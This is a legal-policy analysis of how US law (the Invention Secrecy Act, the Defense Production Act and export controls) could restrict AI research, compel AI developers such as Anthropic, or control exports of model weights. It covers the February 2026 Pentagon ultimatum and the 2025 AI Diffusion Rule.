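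Carl Nicolai and three associates invented the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Time reported that it cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the inventors had turned down NSA research contracts and consulting work. They applied for a patent in October 1977 and received a secrecy order in April 1978, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

The NSA disagreed internally about whether to keep the phasorphone secret. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an agency history in which the research and communications security directorates both opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that Nicolai had used well-known techniques and that it was too late to suppress them. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, nevertheless decided to "err on the side of national security", according to the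 history as quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

The inventors protested, and the press covered both cases widely. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. No court struck down either order, and publicity seems to have been the main reason they were withdrawn. In Nicolai's case, the NSA's own experts had also said that the argument for secrecy was weak. An inventor whose method was new and dangerous might not get an order withdrawn so quickly.

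Academics who published their cryptography instead of patenting it fared better. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an NSA employee unofficially warned that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might violate export law. The researchers consulted university lawyers, and the talk went ahead. In 1979, the NSA's director said that if an inventor had chosen to publish in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

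### File, publish or keep it in-house

Suppose an AI laboratory discovers a training method that makes models much better at finding flaws in software. The laboratory used no government money or classified information.

If a laboratory files a patent application on March 1 and waits to publish, the USPTO might refer the application to the Defense Department and issue a general secrecy order in September. The laboratory would have to cancel its planned paper. Because the Invention Secrecy Act restricts disclosure, the laboratory could probably keep using the method, and could probably sell access to the resulting model if customers couldn't work out the method from it. But it might need a permit to explain the method to new engineers. A rival that discovered the method independently and didn't know about the order could publish the method.

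A laboratory that publishes a full paper still has a year to apply for a US patent. A secrecy order on that application would be nearly pointless, since anyone could have copied the paper, but the government could still order secrecy for important details that appeared only in the application. Publishing first would probably lose the laboratory its patent rights in China and some European countries, which have much stricter rules on earlier disclosure. The laboratory could reduce this loss by filing first and publishing the next day, before the screeners had time to act.

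The laboratory could also keep the method as a trade secret. Under the Act, officials can't issue an order without a patent application, and they can't force a company to file one. The government might never learn that the method exists. The laboratory would have no patent to use against rivals, but many AI companies may accept that because outsiders can't easily see how they trained their models.

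Secrecy orders are also a poor way to control the model itself. A patent application describes how an invention works and would not normally include model weights. An order on the training method could complicate an open-weight release if the weights revealed something about the method, but the Act gives the government no general power over weights.

Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose main changes took effect in 2013, made the secrecy system partly obsolete. It broadened the one-year grace period, for example by covering public use and sales abroad, and it gave inventors a reason to disclose early, because disclosure can block a rival's later patent. The change probably matters less for AI than she suggests, because AI researchers mostly disclose their work in papers, and the older law already gave them a year to file after publication. The larger weakness is that the Invention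 Secrecy Act has depended on inventors wanting patents since it was passed in 1951.

### Are orders on private inventors constitutional?

Nestor argues that a secrecy order is a prior restraint on speech. She asks how the government could justify silencing a private inventor about the inventor's own idea when it couldn't suppress its own classified documents in the Pentagon Papers case. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the test for a prior restraint, so the Act as a whole may be constitutional. She thinks a better challenge would come from an inventor whose order had a weak justification.

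Courts have hardly addressed the question. Nestor searched two legal databases in March 2025 and found only two cases in which someone had raised a First Amendment claim against a secrecy order. In one, the plaintiff had no lawyer and never identified an actual order. In the other, the Damnjanovics sued the Air Force, arguing that the order had stopped them from talking to potential customers. The Air Force replied that no live dispute about their speech remained, because it had already lifted the order and the Damnjanovics were asking only for a declaration. In 2015, the court agreed and dismissed the First Amendment claim, but it let part of the case continue, and the parties settled.

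Nestor also relies on *Farag* (2007), in which an inventor asked for a secrecy order on his own method of enriching uranium and sued when the government refused. The court called the danger from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" to give him standing to sue. Nestor thinks this casts doubt on all secrecy orders. That seems to read too much into the ruling, because the court was deciding whether Farag could sue, and an agency does not need standing to issue an order.

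If an inventor sues while an order is in force, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and sometimes end the case. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports a recent example, an infringement suit over object-identification software that did not challenge a secrecy order. The privilege doesn't always succeed. In *Halpern* (1958), an appeals court held that a compensation claim could go to a closed trial during an active order if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets.

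The government has not had to defend the Act fully on the merits, but it would have reasonable arguments. Applying for a patent is voluntary, and an applicant asks the government for a valuable legal right. That argument is weakened because an order also prevents the inventor from withdrawing the application and publishing the idea without a patent. The Act also provides for yearly review and compensation, which most prior restraints lack. Finally, the Supreme Court has said that the government may stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, and a new method of breaking into military networks could be comparable.

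Nestor wants courts to hear challenges while an order is still secret, and wants inventors to keep their right to sue after it ends. A large AI company would be a better plaintiff than most earlier inventors, since it could afford a long case and hire lawyers with security clearances. But the agency could lift the order shortly before a ruling. The company could then publish, and the court would probably dismiss the case unless it thought the agency was likely to reimpose the order.

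## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI developer to do?

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get companies to deliver what a war effort needs, while the nuclear and patent-secrecy statutes stop information from spreading. The government can probably use the DPA to put its own orders ahead of an AI developer's other customers. It has a reasonable but untested argument that the DPA also lets it override the limits in a developer's contract. Its argument for demanding a new or altered model is weaker, and it has almost no argument for using the DPA to keep research secret.

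### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

Title I of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) contains its powers of compulsion. The mildest is priority, which lets the President, or an agency acting for him, require a company to fill a government order before its other orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping, because the government gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), agencies mostly use Title I through regulations called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An agency attaches a priority rating and a delivery date to a contract, which makes it a rated order. Rated orders are routine in defense purchasing, including for software and IT services.

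The President can also require a company to accept an order if he finds that the company can fill it.

Allocation is the broadest power. The President may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, in what amounts and on what "conditions", whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. During the coronavirus pandemic, officials under both Trump and Biden relied on it to steer vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies towards domestic production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that officials have otherwise barely used allocation since the Korean War.

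The Act defines its terms broadly. "Materials" include raw materials, products, items of supply and the technical information needed to use them. "National defense" covers homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the idea of national defense to subsidise favoured industries. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration turned to the Act to fund fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Subsidies come under Title III, which pays companies to produce more rather than compelling them, but the same definition of national defense applies to Title I.

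There is one significant limit, and its scope is disputed. The President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this as a condition on Title I generally. The statute's wording requires the findings only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. This narrower reading seems better, and under it the Pentagon could place a rated order with a single AI company without finding that anything is scarce.

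### Refusing a rated order

The Commerce Department's regulation on rated orders (15 C.F.R. 700.13) generally requires companies to accept them. A company can't charge the government more than it would charge for a comparable ordinary order, or impose different terms. But it may refuse a rated order on certain grounds, and three of them matter for AI:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
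- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold it in the past two years.

These grounds are only defaults, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse. The company would then have to argue that the Act itself doesn't authorise the order, which is harder and less predictable than pointing to an exception in a regulation.

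A company that willfully disobeys Title I risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual risks up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres, but executives would take the possibility of prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The Act shields a company that obeys from damages for what it does to comply, so a commercial customer whose work the company delayed to make room for a rated order would have difficulty suing.

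Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, according to Rozenshtein. A court can sometimes grant one within days.

### The reporting power

Title VII lets the President demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. President Biden used this power in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. For most models, the threshold was 10^26 computing operations during training. Owners of very large computing clusters also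 had to report them.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

Republicans had called the reporting requirement "overreach". They had a reasonable legal argument, because regular safety reporting is quite different from a study of industrial capacity. The government could have replied that it can't judge what AI companies could contribute to national defense without knowing what their models do and whether foreign spies could steal them. No court decided the question. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for developers to argue that the DPA doesn't reach AI at all, but doesn't make every other demand lawful.

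The reporting power could fill a gap in the patent system, because officials might learn about a training method that a laboratory never tried to patent. They would still need another law to stop the laboratory from publishing it.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon incorporated the company's usage policy, which prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring all of the department's AI contracts to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. That language was incompatible with Anthropic's restrictions.

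On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, the government could use the DPA to compel it to provide its technology on those terms.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not add its own limits on what the military may do to those already set by Congress and the courts. A supplier's veto could also become a practical problem if commanders came to depend on a model and then disagreed with the company about what its policy allowed. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. It also argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with large collections of personal data.

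Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic was fairly isolated but still refused.

The deadline passed without a DPA order, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Because the government never invoked the Act, no court has ruled on what it could have forced Anthropic to do. Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk with the premise of a DPA order, which is that the military can't do without the company's technology. The government could answer that the model was essential and the supplier's conditions were the risk. That position would be coherent, but probably awkward to defend in court.

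Rozenshtein argues that the dispute arose because Congress had not written rules for military AI. If Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military.

### Priority access to computing capacity

The DPA best fits a demand for a service the developer already sells. Suppose the Pentagon needs a large amount of computing for intelligence work during a war, and a developer's servers are full. Title I covers both the service and the data centre that provides it. A developer that sells access to its model every day can't plausibly claim that it doesn't supply that service.

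The Pentagon would place a rated order specifying how much capacity it needed and by when. The developer would have to fill it even if commercial customers got slower responses. A developer that rents its servers would pass the priority rating on to its cloud provider, which would also have to put the order first.

The developer would have a better argument if the Pentagon wanted to use the chips on which the developer trains its next model, because it could say that it keeps this capacity for itself. The government would reply that the same chips can usually run finished models for customers, so the developer already sells this kind of computing. A court would probably accept a modest order. An order that took most of the company's capacity for a year would be much harder to describe as just putting the government ahead of other customers, because it would effectively stop the company from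 developing new models.

### The same model without contractual limits

The Pentagon probably wanted this in February. The government would say that it was ordering an existing product, because the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract would change.

Anthropic would say that the usage policy is part of the service. If no customer can buy Claude without restrictions on its use, the company doesn't supply unrestricted Claude, and the regulation lets it refuse an order for it. Anthropic could also describe the policy as one of its regularly established terms of sale. The rule against discriminating against rated orders would help Anthropic, because it would be asking the Pentagon to accept the same limits it imposes on other customers.

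The government could plausibly reply that "terms of sale or payment" refers to matters such as price and delivery, not to what a buyer does with a product after paying for it. A developer that had relaxed its policy for some customers would also find it hard to argue that the policy was inseparable from the product. Even if the regulation favours the developer, the Commerce Department can override the regulation. The government could also rely on allocation, since the statute lets the President set conditions on how a company provides its services.

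Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right as a reading of the text, but there is very little past practice to support it. During the Korean War, the government used its orders to decide who received scarce metal and for what purpose. An order overriding a seller's objections to how a particular buyer will use its product is of a different kind, even if the word "conditions" is broad enough to cover it.

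Even if the Pentagon won this argument, it might not get everything it wanted, because developers also train models to refuse some requests and changing the contract does not affect that training. If Claude still refused to help with a task, the Pentagon would have to ask for a different model.

### A retrained model

The DPA doesn't clearly authorise the government to make companies produce things they don't already make. A developer could therefore object to an order to retrain a model, because it doesn't currently supply the model the government wants.

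The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Act lets the government compel companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees. He argues that if Congress wanted this, the law ought to say so clearly, and it doesn't. The regulation partly supports him because it lets companies refuse such orders by default.

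The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a frontier model. The major questions doctrine makes this argument riskier, particularly since the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. But the DPA is explicitly a statute for directing the economy, so the government could point to clear authorisation for some compulsion and argue only about how far it extends.

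The nearest example is probably General Motors. In March 2020, Trump told the health secretary to use the DPA to require the company to accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators, which it did not ordinarily make. But the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, and it didn't challenge the order. The episode shows that officials are willing to use the Act in this way, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if a company resisted.

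Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In 2016, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused one such request, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The comparison helps AI developers only to an extent. The All Writs Act fills procedural gaps, while the DPA expressly allows the President to compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position. The Brooklyn phone also ran an older operating system that Apple could already get past. In a separate California case, the FBI wanted Apple to write new software, which is closer to retraining, but the government dropped that case before the court made a final decision.

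Retraining would be difficult to order even if it were lawful. A rated order works well when an official can specify the product and check whether the company delivered it. It's much harder to specify a model that will assist with every lawful military task and otherwise work as well as before. Removing some refusals might change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and the government would depend on the judgment of engineers who opposed the project. The developer could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment by compelling it to express values it rejects, and the law on that question is unsettled.

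### Delivery of the weights

With a copy of the weights, the Pentagon could do its own retraining and wouldn't need the developer's permission for each use. The weights could therefore be the most valuable thing to demand from an AI company.

Model weights may well count as "materials" under the Defense Production Act, because a file that performs a commercial task looks like a product, even if it isn't a physical one. If a court disagreed, the government could argue that weights are technical information, which the definition also covers. But that information has to be ancillary to the use of some other material, and weights are not ancillary to anything in particular.

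The regulation would give many developers a stronger defence. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers sells the model's answers rather than the model itself. It could refuse the order on the grounds that it doesn't supply weights to anyone, or that it holds them for its own use. A developer of open-weight models couldn't use this defence, but the Pentagon wouldn't need to compel it, since anyone can download the weights.

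A developer that has already put a copy of a model in a government-controlled facility is in a weaker position. The government could argue that the developer already supplies weights to at least one customer, and that the government only wants another copy or fewer restrictions on the one it has. The developer would answer that it installed the model for a limited purpose and never sold the file. The terms of the existing contract would then matter a great deal.

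The government would also have to pay, because a rated order is still a contract. The regulation uses comparable orders to judge whether a price is fair, but there may be no comparable order for the complete weights of a leading closed model. The developer could reasonably say that the weights are worth a large part of the company's value.

A court might also note that the DPA once had a separate title for seizing property, which Congress allowed to lapse. If officials could use Title I to obtain a permanent copy of a company's most valuable asset, with no limits on its use, they would regain much of that power without Congress's approval. No court has considered this argument, but such a demand would probably trouble a judge more than a request for priority service would.

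### Silence about research

Suppose a laboratory plans to publish a training method and the Pentagon wants to prevent publication. The Pentagon could order products that use the method, and could perhaps order the laboratory to help apply it. Neither order would forbid publication, because the laboratory could comply with both and still publish the method.

To use the Act to stop a developer from publishing a paper, the government would have to rely on the "conditions" it can attach to an allocation. But those conditions must accompany an allocation of something, and publication doesn't use up a material, service or facility that the military needs. To control the general distribution of a material, officials would also have to find that it was scarce. That would be a strange finding about information that people can copy at almost no cost and that the order is meant to make scarce.

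Title VII's secrecy rule mainly protects companies. If a company requests confidentiality for information it reports to the government, officials generally can't publish it, and an official who willfully discloses it can face criminal penalties. The company can still publish the information itself.

Officials could try to impose secrecy indirectly by forcing a developer to accept a classified contract, which could require secrecy for work the developer performed under it. That secrecy would come from the classification rules, which would not cover research the developer had done independently before the contract. A developer without security clearances might be unable to perform the contract.

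Allocation is better suited to restricting who may use a model. The government could try to reserve a model's computing capacity for approved customers during an emergency, much as it once reserved copper for military factories. This would be an aggressive use of the Act, and the developer would argue that the real aim was to keep the model from certain people. But if there were a real shortage of computing capacity, the government would have a plausible explanation.

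### Is the Act in force?

The DPA was in force on December 3, 2026, but most of it is due to expire on December 11.

Congress has always given the Act an expiry date. It has reauthorised provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, but has occasionally let the Act lapse, most recently in October and November 2025. The defense authorisation law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026.

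In September, Congress extended the DPA again through a stopgap spending law. The House passed the stopgap on September 1 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*), and Trump signed it the next day (Keller, *Trump and the outgoing Congress face a Dec. 11 deadline*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the draft text for the extensions, replaces the September 30 date in the DPA with December 11 and makes no other change to the Act.

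Congress had not passed another extension by December 3. That day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining a new stopgap with the annual defense authorisation bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The White House had suggested a stopgap lasting until March 31 (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). Funding federal agencies would not by itself extend the DPA, which has its own expiry date. The final package would need a separate provision, as the September draft had.

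If the Act lapses, the President can't use Title I to issue new compulsory orders. A few sections have no expiry date, including the protection from damages for companies that comply with orders, the rules on voluntary agreements with industry, and the government's power to review foreign investments. None of these sections would let the Pentagon force an unwilling developer to supply a model.

### What Congress may change

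The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act for five years and rewrite parts of it. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

The bill's Republican sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, then tried to attach it to the defense authorisation bill. In June he filed an amendment containing the same main changes to Title I (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk. As of December 3, congressional leaders had not released the text of the combined year-end package, so it was unclear whether the package would include Davidson's changes or only a new expiry date.

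The table compares current law with H.R. 7688 as introduced.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for Title I orders | The President deems the order "necessary or appropriate" | The President deems it "necessary" |
| Controlling a material's general distribution to civilians | Requires findings about scarcity and hardship | Also requires a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency; limited to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days |
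| Maximum fine under Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Demands for information | "Necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion | "Necessary"; no collection of sensitive personal information |
| Where to challenge an action under the Act | No single designated court | Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The effect of the emergency requirement depends on how courts read it. The Congressional Research Service thinks it could restrict all of Title I. Under that reading, the Pentagon would have had to connect its demand to a declared emergency to use Title I against Anthropic. But the requirement appears in the bill's subsection on the general distribution of materials to civilians, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't apply to an order placed with one company. Even the broader reading might not protect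 developers much, because dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in force and officials could look for one that fits. If Congress wants to prevent another ultimatum like the one in February, it should probably apply the requirement explicitly to priority orders and compelled contracts.

Another provision of the bill would let the heads of agencies that exercise the President's Title I powers, in consultation with an interagency committee, waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies" through priorities and allocations. If a model counted as a critical technology, an agency head might be able to waive the regulation that lets a company refuse to supply something it doesn't sell. The Commerce Department can already override that protection, but the bill would give agency heads express authority from Congress, which would help the government in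 court.

The narrower information power would make it somewhat harder to revive the reporting rule from Executive Order 14110. Officials would have to show that they needed each kind of report, and could no longer rely on the President's discretion to decide they were appropriate.

The bill would create an Emerging Technology Subcommittee to study how new technologies affect national defense and supply chains. The subcommittee would have to consider including AI and robotics in its definition of covered technology. It would report its findings each year but could not give orders to companies. The bill doesn't settle whether the government can order a developer to drop its usage limits, retrain a model or hand over its weights.

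## How can export law control model weights?

Export law can require a company to get permission before certain goods, software or knowledge reach foreigners, whereas the DPA is a poor tool for keeping a model away from anyone. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used export law to write the first US control on model weights. It never enforced that control and repealed it on November 19, 2026, so the export control list no longer has an entry for model weights. But the statute that authorized it is still in force, and the department could probably write another control without new legislation.

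### From the statute to a licence

ECRA authorises the President to regulate exports of technology and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons. The President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. Before 2018, presidents relied for long periods on IEEPA to keep the EAR in force.

An exporter first checks whether its item is on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for model weights was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment (A) or software (D). The entry also gives the reasons for the control, which determine where exports need a licence. An exporter might need a licence to send an item to China but not to Canada.

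If exporting to a destination requires a licence, the exporter first looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, because most applications have very little chance of approval under a presumption of denial. In January 2026, for example, the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

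Items not on the list usually need no licence. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to companies on BIS's Entity List of restricted parties, and for certain weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS can also tell a single company that it needs a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter.

ECRA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum, over unlicensed re-exports. Its compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software,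 pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports in a case involving a Chinese military university, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

A penalty set at twice the value of the transaction would be awkward to calculate for model weights, because a laboratory might copy a file worth billions of dollars to its own foreign office and charge nothing.

### What counts as exporting a weights file

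Under the EAR, an export includes sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Uploading model weights from the United States to a server in Singapore is an export, as is flying there with a copy on a laptop. Sending the file from Singapore to India is a re-export, and giving it to a different user within Singapore can be an in-country transfer. BIS can require a licence for all of these.

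A company can store unclassified technology abroad without it counting as an export if the technology is encrypted end to end to a specified standard and the company doesn't intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A company that knowingly gives a foreigner the key loses this exception.

A developer can generally give model weights to another American inside the United States, unless it knows that the recipient will export them illegally. But giving them to a foreign colleague in the United States may be a "deemed export". The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons for this purpose. A deemed export can happen through a conversation or an inspection, even if the recipient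 takes nothing away.

Suppose BIS required a licence to send a certain model's weights to China but not to France, and made no exception for deemed exports. A laboratory in San Francisco has three engineers working on the model. The first is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and the laboratory needs a licence before it gives her a copy of the weights. The second is a French citizen on the same kind of visa, and the laboratory doesn't need a licence to give him a copy. The third was born in China but has a green card, so the rule doesn't apply to him. The laboratory would need to know each engineer's citizenship and immigration status and restrict access to the weights accordingly. It could keep employing the first engineer, but she might be unable to do much of her job while BIS considered the licence application.

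BIS listed weights as technology, which matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a finished program. Weights somewhat resemble object code, since people can't usefully read them, but the classification makes a developer's argument for treating them like object code much weaker. BIS can also exempt deemed exports from a particular control, as it did when it restricted advanced chips in 2022.

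Broad controls could damage AI research, including safety work. International teams built many of the most advanced models, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine on technology policy. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. A similar effect seems plausible for AI, because a laboratory testing whether its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen needs expert biologists, and some of the best will be foreign.

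It is less clear whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model without obtaining its weights has received an export. The June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on that question.

### The January 2025 control

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule mainly covered chips, but it also contained what Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls the "first-ever export controls on AI model weights".

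According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the new entry covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations during training, the same as for most models in President Biden's 2023 reporting order.

The control made sense alongside the restrictions on chips, because a country that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model could get around much of that shortage by obtaining a finished one. Cremean (2026) notes that adversaries can use AI created in the United States to advance their own military and economic power.

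The rule also covered some weights that developers trained abroad. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. In June 2026, for instance, BIS penalised the German company Bosch about $36 million over German-made sensors and software for Huawei. Bosch's subsidiaries had used equipment that was a product of US technology. The Diffusion Rule created a similar provision for model weights, so a developer couldn't escape the control just by training its model abroad.

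The rule set a worldwide licence requirement but applied it differently by country. Miller & Chevalier describes three tiers for chips and weights. The first was exempt from licensing, the second had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, had a presumption of denial. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 countries in the first tier. Other accounts give 19, probably because they include the United States.

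Close allies were exempt from the licence requirement under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It depended on where the recipient had its headquarters as well as where the model weights were going, so a Chinese company's London office couldn't use it just because the United Kingdom was an ally.

Many friendly countries, including some members of the European Union, were in the second tier. The European Commission complained about their "second-tier status", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule sent 120 nations a message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. These complaints were mostly about access to chips, and the control on weights attracted much less attention.

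### Does a model cross the threshold?

A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers in the model, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

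A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters (500 billion) and 4 × 10^13 training tokens (40 trillion) needs:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is 20 percent above the threshold. If the developer cut the training data to 30 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25, and the control would not apply. Suppose each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and did useful work 40 percent of the time. The larger training run would then take 10,000 chips almost a year, or 100,000 chips about five weeks. In early 2025, very few companies could afford that.

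For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate should count only those parameters. If our example used a tenth of its parameters at a time, training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold, even though the file would be just as large.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. A developer with better training methods can get the same abilities from fewer operations, and can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. But developers can calculate the amount before training begins, when there is no model to test for dangerous abilities. A regulator could reasonably use computation to decide which models to examine more closely, but using it as the only test for whether a company may export a model's weights is harder to defend.

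### How publication takes weights outside the rules

The EAR generally do not apply to published information and software. Technology or software counts as published when it is publicly available without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on a public website. A related exclusion covers research whose results scientists ordinarily share broadly and intend to publish, if they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This exclusion usually covers a university team writing a paper but not a company that keeps its training methods secret.

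Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the Diffusion Rule also did not control models whose weights were freely available to the public.

As a result, if BIS refused the developer of our 1.2 × 10^26 model a licence to send the weights to a carefully vetted company abroad, the developer could instead post them on a public website, where that company and anyone in the Chinese military could download them. Most developers of leading closed models would never give their weights away, but a developer that already planned an open release would avoid the control entirely.

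Whether the file counts as published could depend on the terms of release. A developer that gives it only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass it on has not published it in this sense. A licence that lets anyone copy the file but prohibits certain uses is a harder case, although the developer would have a good argument that the licence restricts use, not dissemination.

### Should Commerce close the exclusion?

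One argument for applying export controls to open releases is that they are permanent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the government thinks a model is too dangerous to send to one foreign company without a licence, it seems inconsistent to let the developer release it to everyone without one.

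Supporters of the exclusion reply that restricting open models wouldn't work very well and would hurt the United States. One article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, predicts that such controls would be "porous and ineffective" and would disrupt innovation and American influence. Many users would download a similar model from another country. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't build advanced models from scratch.

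That argument depends on China continuing to release its models, which has become less certain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies on October 16, 2026, many of them aimed at AI. Companies must register exports of these technologies while the ministry considers the draft. It isn't yet clear how far the new controls will restrict open release. If China did restrict such releases, the United States would lose less by narrowing its own exclusion, because users would have fewer alternatives. But Beijing might be responding to American controls, in which case each government could end up citing the other's restrictions to justify its own.

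A writer in Tech Policy Press takes a position between these two, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but arguing that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as developers of closed models. The first Just Security article similarly argues that the method of release should depend on each model's risks. Considering each model's risks seems better than excluding all open models from control or controlling them all. Restricting a file that anyone can already download would achieve little, so a sensible rule would cover only a model's first release, and only if tests had shown a serious danger that existing open models didn't already pose.

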